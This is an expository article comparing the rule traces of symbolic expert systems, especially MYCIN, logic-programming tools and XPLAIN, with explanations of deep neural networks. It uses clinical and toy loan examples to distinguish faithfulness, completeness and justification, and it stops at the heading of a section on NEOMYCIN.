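# Explaining AI Decisions: Symbolic Reasoning Traces Compared with Explanations of Deep Networks

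## Explanations, traces and the difference between rules and networks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods for making the decisions of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. Some medical advice programs of the 1970s, including MYCIN, could already list the rules behind a diagnosis. Interest in explanation faded as less readable statistical methods took over. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) dates its return to the mid-2010s, noting that in 2016 the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation and the American defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI. Explanation can now be a legal duty. *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article for the French data protection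 authority, cites a French law on administrative decisions made by algorithm. The public body responsible must be able to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case.

How hard it is to explain a decision depends on the kind of program that made it. A *symbolic system* reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules or logical formulas to named facts. A *deep network* is a model made of many layers of numerical operations, with settings learned from data. Many people hold that symbolic systems give more traceable explanations, and testing that belief requires knowing what each kind of program does.

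### Rules, facts and inference engines

In a symbolic system, a fact is a statement about the case at hand, such as "this patient is 64" or "this patient smokes". A rule names a set of conditions and the conclusion that follows from them. Stan and colleagues give a schematic example, in which anyone over 60 who smokes is at high risk. The inference engine is a general-purpose program that compares the rules' conditions with the facts it holds. It picks a rule whose conditions are all met and "fires" it, which means carrying out the rule's conclusion and often adding a new fact to the store. The new fact may meet the conditions of another rule, so the cycle repeats until no rule applies. An engine can also work backward from a conclusion that someone wants to establish, finding the rules that would yield it and checking their conditions against the facts. Either way, all the knowledge about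 medicine or lending is in the rules, where a person can read it, rather than in the engine.

A *trace* is a record of the steps a system took from input to conclusion. In a symbolic system, it can be a *rule trace*, which lists the rules that fired and the facts that made them fire. Producing this list takes almost no extra work, since the engine has to find those rules and facts anyway and the programmer only has to save them.

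Berkouk and colleagues illustrate the symbolic approach with a deliberately silly task, telling photographs of giraffes from photographs of cats. The researcher starts from the common knowledge that giraffes have long necks and writes a procedure that measures how much of the animal is neck. In the invented data, the neck takes up more than 30% of the body in 97% of giraffes and 5% of cats, so the program labels an animal a giraffe if its neck is above 30% and a cat otherwise. On new photographs, it gives the right label 93% of the time. The researcher chose what to measure and used the data to set the threshold. When the program mislabels a cat, one can see at once what went wrong.

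### What a deep network computes

A researcher who uses deep networks gives the network the raw image instead of choosing such a quantity. Whenever the network produces the wrong label, the training procedure slightly changes its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reduce the error. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton's team used a network with 60 million parameters to cut the best error rate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, by about ten percentage points.

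What happens inside each layer is simple. In the plainest design, a layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a grid of learned weights *W*, adds a list of learned offsets *b*, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function *f*, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero:

*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

The list *h* is the input to the next layer, and the last layer outputs scores for the possible answers. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight and every intermediate number, so a network also leaves an exact trace, but it is too long for a person to read. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that classifying one image with ResNet, a popular network of the time, takes about 10<sup>10</sup> arithmetic operations on some 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> parameters. Reading through those operations at one per second would take a little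 over three hundred years.

Even a short list of these numbers could not be read as reasons, because nobody gave them a meaning. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Assigning meanings after training is also difficult. A neuron is one of the numbers in a layer, together with the weights that produce it. Researchers who examined single neurons found that many of them respond to several kinds of thing at once, so a high value does not have a single interpretation.

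A network can also learn a method that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this kind of analysis, can show which internal computations produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider its evidence the strongest available about a network's workings, but they also describe the work as resource-intensive and often incomplete.

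### The claim in a strong form and a weak form

The belief that symbolic systems are easier to trace than neural networks is still common. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) calls symbolic and rule-based representations "inherently more transparent" than neural ones. *NEURON* (2026), a paper on explaining clinical predictions, says rule-based results are highly interpretable because people can trace the reasoning behind them.

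The strong version of the claim is that a symbolic system's rule trace already explains its decision, whereas a network produces no such explanation and any account of its decision is guesswork after the fact. The weaker version is that the trace faithfully records the system's steps, which may or may not explain the decision.

A good deal of evidence fits the weak form and counts against the strong one. Berkouk and colleagues report that some French administrations calculate benefits with plain systems of rules but cannot explain the results. The code is decades old, and programmers have added each change in the law on top of the last. Presumably the computer still applies the rules exactly as written, but officials can no longer say what the rules do as a whole. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a branching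 series of questions that ends in an answer) could be less transparent than a compact network. Stan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to symbolic explanation, concede that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people will understand an explanation, and that its size, naming and layout all matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to the word "inherently". They argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be tested like any other claim about interpretability. They had in mind the recent case of attention, a component of language networks that gives some words more weight than others. Many researchers had believed that attention directly showed what a network relied on, until experiments cast doubt on this.

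### Four questions that "explainable" runs together

Lipton complained that people used "interpretability" to mean several different ideas. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still finds the concept ill-defined and often treated as a single property. Comparing rules with networks requires separating four questions.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry about a case in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

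An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. An imaginary system illustrates this by highlighting parts of a text as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, although the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning. So neither users' approval nor their success can establish that an explanation is faithful.

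They also think explanations that simplify cannot be perfectly faithful, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was correct, since an explanation can accurately describe how a system reached a wrong decision. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST.

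**Completeness** is whether an explanation includes everything that mattered to the decision. Every line of an explanation can be true even if it omits the factor that decided the outcome. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), following Kulesza and colleagues, calls an explanation sound if it adheres to how the model works and complete if it covers the model's full extent. A printout of all ten billion operations in a network is as complete as an explanation can be, but it is useless to nearly everyone. Gilpin and colleagues would therefore judge a method of explanation by how it behaves across the whole range from simple to complete, rather than at a single point.

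*Justification* means the grounds for thinking a rule or conclusion correct, as distinct from the steps that led to it. Swartout, who worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis, gave the classic statement of this distinction in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). He observed that one can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. A program can likewise apply a medical rule when the medical reason for it appears nowhere in the code. When medical students and fellows tried the program, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain in person that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

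Whether an explanation is useful depends on its reader. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who explains a finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, had reached the same view long before. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) listed fidelity to the system's actual reasoning first. They also required the program to answer follow-up questions, offer a different explanation when the first one fails, and take account of what the user already knows.

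The weak form of the claim is only that the record is faithful. The strong form also requires the record to include what mattered and to be clear enough for its reader to follow, since otherwise it has not explained the decision to that reader. Whether the strong form also requires a justification depends on what the reader was asking. An engineer looking for a bug may not care why the rule is medically sound, but a patient might.

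### Kinds of explanation

Some models, such as a decision tree with four questions, are designed so that a person can follow them. Lipton's strictest test for such a model is whether someone could take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A *post-hoc explanation* instead comes from a separate procedure, after the model has produced its answer. Lipton adds that the reasons people give for their own decisions also seem post-hoc, since nobody can inspect the workings of the brain that made them.

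Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and global if it describes a model's overall patterns. A rule trace is a local explanation, while the full set of rules is a global one and may be far too long to read.

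Post-hoc explanations take several forms. *Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. An *abductive explanation* is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are. A *counterfactual* states how the output would differ if a named input were different. A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a set of rules, fitted to imitate another model's outputs. A surrogate can be mistaken for the model it imitates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that rules extracted from a network often describe an approximation of its behaviour rather than the computation inside it, so they are not evidence that the network used rules to produce its answer.

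Two other cases do not fit neatly into the division between rules and networks. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model, a deep network trained on text, writes before its answer. It reads like a trace, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is faithful. A *neurosymbolic system* combines a neural network with explicit rules or logic. Typically, the network turns an image or text into symbols, and the system then applies the rules to those symbols. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that where the rules remain explicit, the explanation is faithful to the symbolic part of the computation but does not show how the network produced its symbols.

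Researchers have to test people to find out how explanations affect them. In *forward simulation*, one of the tests Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, a person predicts what the model will output for a given case. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Studies of people who make decisions with an AI's help test for *overreliance*, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

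### A toy loan rule

One small example will serve for comparing these explanations. A lender decides on applications by this rule:

> Approve the loan if (stable income AND no past default) OR a guarantor.

The condition for approval is (*S* ∧ *N*) ∨ *G*, where *S* stands for a stable income, *N* for no past default and *G* for a guarantor. A programmer could also write it as two rules, one approving anybody with a stable income and no past default, and the other approving anybody with a guarantor. A network could learn from examples to give the same answers. Each of the three facts is either true or false, so there are only eight possible kinds of applicant, and five of them meet the condition. All three facts are true of the applicant in the example.

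## How a rule-based system records and replays its inferences

A group at Stanford built MYCIN in the mid-1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) says that MYCIN took about 20 person-years to build and had roughly 500 rules, but that physicians never used it routinely. Its builders published its workings in great detail, so readers can still follow one of its rule traces line by line.

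The explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's builders, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the group's own history of the project, describes how the group realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

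### Backward chaining and the history tree

MYCIN's engine works backward from a conclusion, a method that *Rule-Based Expert Systems* reduces to a short function that calls itself. If a goal is not among the known facts, the function finds a rule that concludes it and treats each of the rule's conditions as a new goal. If no rule concludes the goal, it asks the user. Most of MYCIN's rules give only partial evidence, so the full program also tries other rules about the same goal and combines their evidence.

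While it does this, the program builds a *history tree*. Each node is a goal, and the node holds the question put to the user, if there was one, and the rules tried. For every rule the tree records whether it succeeded and, if it failed, which of its clauses was false. When a condition sets up a new goal, that goal hangs below the rule that needed it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of such a tree, which looks roughly like this:

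```
GOAL: identity of organism 1          (question 7)
   Rule 009: failed
   Rule 003: succeeded
      GOAL: category of organism 1
         Rule 037: succeeded
            GOAL: was the infection hospital-acquired?   (question 15)
```

To show a rule to a doctor, the program must translate LISP into English. One condition of Rule 009 reads `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)`. SAME tests whether a property has a given value, CNTXT stands for the organism under discussion, and MORPH is its morphology, or shape. SAME has a template with blanks, and each property has an English phrase to fill them, so the program translates the condition as "The morphology of the organism is coccus". The rules use only 60 such building blocks, and once these have templates, a new rule made from them needs no new explanatory text. The program generates the English from the same expression that the interpreter executes,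 so changing a rule also changes its description.

### WHY goes up the tree and HOW goes down

At question 15 in the printed session, the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program displays the reason, which is that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and then Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection also did not start in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The same rule also gives weak evidence (0.1) for a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

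The doctor types WHY again, which moves the explanation up one goal. The program is looking for the category because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. The blood sample came from a normally sterile source, so under this rule any member of the category that matches the organism in its need for air is a strong candidate (0.9).

HOW goes in the opposite direction, down the chain of reasoning. Each line of the display has a number, and the doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program knew that the organism was facultative. The program replies that rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The doctor then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain and gets the reply "You said so", with a reference to question 11. The trace ends there. If the doctor misread the laboratory report, every step above that answer would still follow correctly from it.

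After the consultation, the program could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found Rule 033. The rule's second clause required a coccus, a round bacterium, but the organism was already known to be a rod, so the program had never tried the rule. Scott and colleagues also show the program listing all the rules that failed because of one fact. A proof of the final diagnosis would not contain this information, since failed rules play no part in it.

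### Certainty factors

The 0.8 and 0.9 in these displays are *certainty factors*, numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how strongly evidence counts against or for a conclusion. When a rule fires, the program multiplies the certainty of the rule's weakest condition by the rule's own factor. For example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 contributes 0.4 if its weakest condition has a certainty of 0.5. If the weakest condition's certainty is 0.2 or less, the program ignores the rule.

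Two positive factors *X* and *Y* for the same conclusion combine as

*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

so the second piece of evidence closes part of the gap that the first one left below certainty. In one consultation, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. Three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The display gives only these running totals, but the formula can be worked backward to show that the rules contributed about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42.

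If one factor is positive and the other negative, the combined value is

(*X* + *Y*) / (1 − min(|*X*|, |*Y*|))

Evidence of 0.55 for a conclusion and −0.5 against it gives 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. An earlier version of the formula simply subtracted the evidence against from the evidence for. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter by the MYCIN group, describes how this could go wrong. Eight or nine rules might together bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold for the program to use it. The revised formula leaves the conclusion above 0.99.

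The trace reports this arithmetic exactly, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The group acknowledged that many certainty factors mixed the likelihood of a disease with the harm of missing it. One rule for burned patients favoured *Pseudomonas* over other plausible bacteria because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. The numbers also depend on how the rules are written. Suppose any one of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.5, and a patient has all three. A single rule joining the findings with "or" gives 0.5, but three separate rules give 0.875. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* found that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them. A doctor who reads 0.74 for *E. coli* sees the number the program used, but would be wrong to take it as a 74% chance.

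### What the record guarantees

The history tree is reliable because the interpreter builds it while applying the rules, so nobody has to infer the steps from the program's behaviour. The interpreter marks a rule as successful when it has found that the conditions hold and has carried out the conclusion, so every step listed as taken did run.

Another person can also repeat the run, since nothing in the procedure depends on chance and the same rules and answers lead to the same steps. But two rules with the same number may differ. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints a Rule 037 that requires an aerobic organism and has no condition about hospitals. The Rule 037 in the session above requires a facultative organism and an infection from outside hospital. Anyone replaying that session with the older rule would see it fail. An auditor therefore needs both the trace and a copy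 of the rules as they stood on the day of the session.

Someone who suspects a rule is wrong can change it, run the case again and compare the results. This is practical because the engine doesn't have to change. *SemTree* (2026) uses the same approach to enforce written policies, such as a ban on shopping listings that promise to make people taller. The system turns the policy into a tree of questions, and a trained model answers them. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer at one node can correct it and replay the tree, which may reveal a violation the system had missed. The replay shows exactly what the correction changed, but not why the model gave the wrong answer.

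None of this gives a medical reason for any rule, which MYCIN's trace generally lacked.

### Justifications in logic programming

Logic programming treats a program as a set of facts and rules and asks what follows from them. A justification is usually a *proof tree*, with the conclusion at the top, the conditions of the rule that yielded it underneath, and facts at the bottom. In *answer set programming* (ASP), which many recent tools use, a rule may also contain "not", meaning that the program cannot derive the statement that follows. One program can then have several solutions, which the field calls answer sets. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, give a small example about donkeys, inspired by the Town Musicians of Bremen. In the notation, `:-` means "if":

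```
donkey(d).
age(d, 25).
old(X)      :- donkey(X), age(X, A), A > 10.
musician(X) :- donkey(X), not sold(X).
sold(X)     :- donkey(X), old(X), not musician(X).
```

This has two answer sets. In one the donkey becomes a musician, and in the other its owner sells it. For the second, a tool named xclingo justifies the sale, in outline, like this:

```
sold(d)
|__ donkey(d)
|__ old(d)
    |__ donkey(d)
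    |__ age(d, 25)
```

Every fact in this tree is also true in the answer set where the donkey stays free, so the tree does not show why this donkey was sold instead of joining the band. Another tool, xASP2, adds a node for the missing assumption that the donkey is not a musician. The program allows either choice, so there is no deeper reason for that assumption.

xclingo omits justifications for "not" by design. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020) illustrate why in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, using the example of a light that is still off after 20 time steps. Justifying every "not" would mean listing all the combinations of actions that could have turned the light on but never occurred.

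These trees also differ from MYCIN's in that they leave out the solver's actual path to the answer, including its guesses and dead ends. An ASP program has no explicit order of steps, and most solvers find answers by a general search that does not resemble a person following rules. xclingo therefore rewrites the program so that each rule leaves a marker if its conditions hold in the solution, then assembles the markers into trees when the solver has finished. Each tree is a proof that the answer follows from the rules. This makes it an unusually safe post-hoc explanation, since every link is an instance of a rule in the program and anyone can check it.

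The s(CASP) system is closer to MYCIN, because it starts from a query and works backward. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its justification for a successful query as the trace of the derivation. The system can also derive and justify a negative conclusion, such as a loan refusal, because before running it generates a *dual* for each set of rules, which states when they all fail. Under the dual for the toy loan, the lender does not approve if there is no guarantor and either the income is unstable or there has been a default.

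Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, tried s(CASP) on a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. When it chose ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug, for one patient, the justification listed the stage of the disease and a low measurement of the heart's pumping. It also listed the absence of evidence of pregnancy or earlier angioedema (a dangerous swelling), both of which a doctor would want to check. The justification from xclingo for the same choice included the diagnosis and the measurement but not the contraindications. Generating justifications slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%, on a run that took about a third of a second.

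Some of these tools let programmers write the English themselves. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code and used a later version of xclingo to explain the verdicts. For an invented assault, the top line of the output is "It is evident that Carlo (perpetrator) caused injuries to Beatrice (victim)". The lines below it give two reasons, that Carlo caused Beatrice to suffer a skin lesion and that he meant to harm her. The tool took less than a tenth of a second on average to produce each explanation. The words "It is evident that" come from a label the programmer attached to the conclusion, and nothing in the logic corresponds to them. MYCIN's templates allowed less freedom, so the English stayed closer to the rule.

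### A clinical trace engine from 2026

Das (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, tested rule traces on a much larger scale. Das adds an explanation engine to an existing diagnostic program that compares patients' findings with a *knowledge graph*, a network of encoded medical facts. The engine turns the program's output into typed facts and applies explicit rules to them. One rule, for instance, identifies critical evidence that nobody has measured. Another recommends a test for it, but only if a fixed policy lists that test for the disease.

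For example, one patient with possible dengue fever had abnormally concentrated blood and a slightly low platelet count, both of which supported the diagnosis. The white blood cell measurement added no support, and the trace records that result separately from missing data. No one had yet run the specific laboratory tests for dengue, so the engine could recommend them.

The evaluation covered three diseases for each of 6,720 patients, and all 20,160 traces were complete, meaning that each step came with its premises, a rule identifier, a conclusion and a reason or source. A complete trace may not include everything that mattered to the diagnosis, since the engine takes the disease scores as given. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes the program that calculates those scores. That program has its own inference trace, which the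 new engine does not recompute.

The audit also found 3,036 records, out of about a million, in which one file listed a measurement as observed and another listed it as missing. These fell into three repeated patterns, so the cause was evidently inconsistent labelling in the exported data. Keeping such records made it possible to locate the fault this precisely. Das says the results establish "structural and implementation auditability, not clinical correctness or utility". A wrong medical rule would pass all these checks, although a clinician reading the trace might spot it.

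### The trace of the toy loan

Suppose the lender's program holds the loan policy as two rules, tries them in order and stops at the first one that fires. For the applicant with a stable income, no past default and a guarantor, it produces this trace:

```
GOAL: approve the loan
   Rule 1: IF stable income AND no past default THEN approve
      stable income: true
      no past default: true
   Rule 1 fired. Loan approved. Stop.
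```

Every line of the trace is accurate, and a second run would give the same result. But the trace omits the guarantor, who alone would have been enough for approval. If the programmer had put the guarantor rule first, the decision would be unchanged for each of the eight kinds of applicant, but this applicant's trace would list the guarantor and omit the income and the credit record. Of the five kinds of applicant the lender approves, only this one satisfies both rules, so only its explanation depends on their order.

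MYCIN would probably have stopped early as well, because the loan rules leave no uncertainty. It kept trying rules while the evidence was partial, but in one printed exchange it had skipped Rule 178 because the rule's conclusion was already certain. A backward-chaining program asks for a fact only when it needs one, so it might never ask about a guarantor, and the file would then contain no answer for an auditor to find. xclingo, which prints alternative causes side by side, should give two trees for this applicant. s(CASP) returns one derivation at a time, so the user would have to ask for the second.

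The applicant could easily wrongly conclude from the first trace that the loan depended on their income. If they later lost their job, they might not reapply, even though the same guarantor would still secure the loan. An auditor can discover that the guarantor is enough by deleting Rule 1 and rerunning the case, but has to think of trying it.

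## What a rule trace leaves out

The MYCIN group also wanted to teach its rules to medical students, using a tutoring program called GUIDON that took them through patient cases. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) recalled that building GUIDON had looked as simple as reusing MYCIN's explanation facility, and that he was surprised how little the facility could do for a student. The WHY and HOW commands showed which rule needed the answer to a question and what the rule would conclude. But MYCIN had no information about why the rule was right, or why a doctor should ask that question before another.

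### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. In April 1975 Clancey wrote an essay asking why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct, he recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993).

The rule exists because the drug forms deposits in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The program contains only an age test and a prohibition, so its trace for a six-year-old would accurately list the child's age and the rule that excluded the drug, but not the reason for the rule.

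A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, the doctor may accept black teeth as a side effect of treatment. MYCIN cannot make that comparison, because it has no record that the rule protects teeth. Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis from the fungus *Coccidioides* in the San Francisco Bay Area. People there normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time unusual winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. An expert who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them from its rules.

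The rule left out the reasons because tetracycline affects growing bone in the same way from patient to patient, so the program had nothing to check. Many physicians could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or took so long to think of reasons that they evidently had not been using them. It's also unclear where a justification should stop. Explaining how the drug binds to bone, for example, would soon involve chemical bonding. Clancey thought most people would be satisfied once the explanation reached something they already accepted, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth.

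Some rules, such as "if the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant", can be understood without an explanation of the mechanism behind them. Leaving out the mechanism matters most for rules about causes and treatments. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) gives the example of MYCIN recommending a pair of antibiotics against *Pseudomonas*. The drugs are combined because they work better together, but the rule doesn't include that reason.

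### Support, structure and strategy in Rule 543

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds and illustrated them with Rule 543, the steroids rule:

```
IF   the infection is meningitis
     only circumstantial evidence is available
     the infection is bacterial
     the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN the cause may be E. coli (0.4),
     Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2)
     or Pseudomonas aeruginosa (0.1)
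```

*Support* is the justification for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

*Structure* is how the rule's concepts fit together. All three organisms are Gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that make someone a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences. A doctor who knows these groupings can see Rule 543 as one case of a general pattern. MYCIN had no explicit record of the groupings, and its knowledge base didn't even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

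*Strategy* is the plan for what to consider next. A doctor might ask about steroids at this point to widen the range of possible diagnoses before settling on one, but Rule 543 contains no such plan.

One printed session shows what a user sees without this knowledge. The program asks whether the patient is a compromised host, and the doctor types WHY three times. Rule 343 concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Rule 395 concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received steroids, and Rule 543 depends on whether the patient has received steroids. These are the program's real steps, but they run opposite to the biology, in which steroids suppress the immune system. The first two rules let the program avoid asking about steroids directly. MYCIN's rule language had no way to label one link as a cause and another as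 a shortcut, so the reader has to work out which is which.

Sometimes a less detailed statement explains more. Rule 500 is a table that converts the protein level in spinal fluid into certainty factors for four types of meningitis, across five ranges. An expert summarised it for Clancey by saying that a low level suggests a virus and a high one suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. The more general idea behind this was that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production. A student would probably learn more from the expert's explanation than from a trace that quotes the table exactly.

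### What the order of the rules conceals

MYCIN checks a rule's clauses in the order they appear, and each clause may start a new line of questioning, so the order matters even though "A and B" is logically the same as "B and A". Rule 543 mentions meningitis before bacteria because its author wanted to settle the general diagnosis before the specific one. Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, begins with the same three clauses, then checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic. If the last two clauses were swapped, the program could ask whether a toddler is an alcoholic. The rule's five clauses all look alike in the trace, although three set the context, one prevents a pointless question, and one contains the medical evidence.

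MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". It decides whether the program considers bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis, and it can put alcoholism ahead of steroids because Rule 535 has a lower number. In one consultation, the program asks in turn about crowded housing, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. There is no diagnostic plan behind this sequence, though a student might try to learn one from it.

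An author could have written down why the clauses were in that order, but the order of the rules had no medical reason, so any medical reason a program gave for it would be made up.

### An accurate record of unexplained rules

Clancey's examples show that a rule trace is not a full explanation. A student could read every trace MYCIN produced and still not learn why young children shouldn't take tetracycline.

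A rule trace can be faithful despite what it leaves out. MYCIN never reasoned about bones or teeth, so a trace that listed them among its steps would be less faithful than the one it produced. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) say that MYCIN's mechanism "accurately portrays what the system is doing", in the same passage where they criticise it for leaving out strategy. Wallis and Shortliffe also call its responses accurate, but add that a user has to display all the relevant rules to understand the overall reasoning.

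MYCIN's display left out some of the program's own activity. When a user asked why MYCIN was requesting a fact, it showed the medical rule that needed the fact. It did not show the interpreter's decision to ask the user, perhaps because no rule had supplied the answer. This left a gap in both the record of what the program did and the justification for it, but the gap could be fixed because the interpreter's procedure is ordinary program code. A later version of NEOMYCIN, Clancey's successor to MYCIN, reported these decisions, but Hasling and colleagues found the reports uninformative for most users.

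Newer symbolic systems have the same problem. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey sympathetic to symbolic methods, cites several earlier reviews that still found the justification of individual steps insufficient. This matters in practice because auditors in one experiment responded more to justifications than to other explanations.

### XPLAIN and the derivation of a program

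The easiest fix is to write a reason next to each rule. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. If a rule was too complex for the user, the program displayed a short justification that the builder had attached. Swartout pointed out that stored text can go out of date, because a programmer can change the code and forget to update the text. MYCIN's English explanations did not have this problem because the program generated them from its rules.

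Swartout (1983) tried to build the reasons into the construction of the program. His system, XPLAIN, includes an automatic programmer, a program that writes another program, and it rewrote major portions of the digitalis adviser. It works from two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts, such as that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous irregular rhythm. The *domain principles* describe what to do with such facts. According to one principle, if a finding causes a dangerous change that the drug also causes, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

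The automatic programmer starts with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals. When it reaches the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compares the principle with the facts and finds two matches, potassium and calcium. It writes code to check each one, and keeps breaking down goals until it reaches simple built-in operations. It saves the tree of goals, along with the principles and facts it used to break them down. When a doctor asks why the program requests the potassium level, XPLAIN finds that step in the tree and translates the principle and facts behind it into English.

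The old adviser kept a trace as well. When a user asked why it needed the calcium level, the trace listed checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of beginning therapy. XPLAIN's answer to the potassium question describes the danger to the heart, adds that digitalis increases it, and concludes that the dose should be lower. The old trace also included bookkeeping steps that would puzzle most doctors, such as adding a condition to the list of "reasons of reduction". XPLAIN's principles mark such steps, so its explanations leave them out.

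This kind of justification is unusually good because it shows the reasons that produced the code. But somebody has to state the medical knowledge formally enough for a machine to write a program from it. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, praised XPLAIN's explanations but thought they suited the engineers who build such systems better than other users. A later framework, the Explainable Expert System, took the same approach. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, report that developers were slow to adopt it. They suggest that the extra knowledge seemed a burden to people whose programs could already reason without it.

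### NEOMYCIN's explicit strategy

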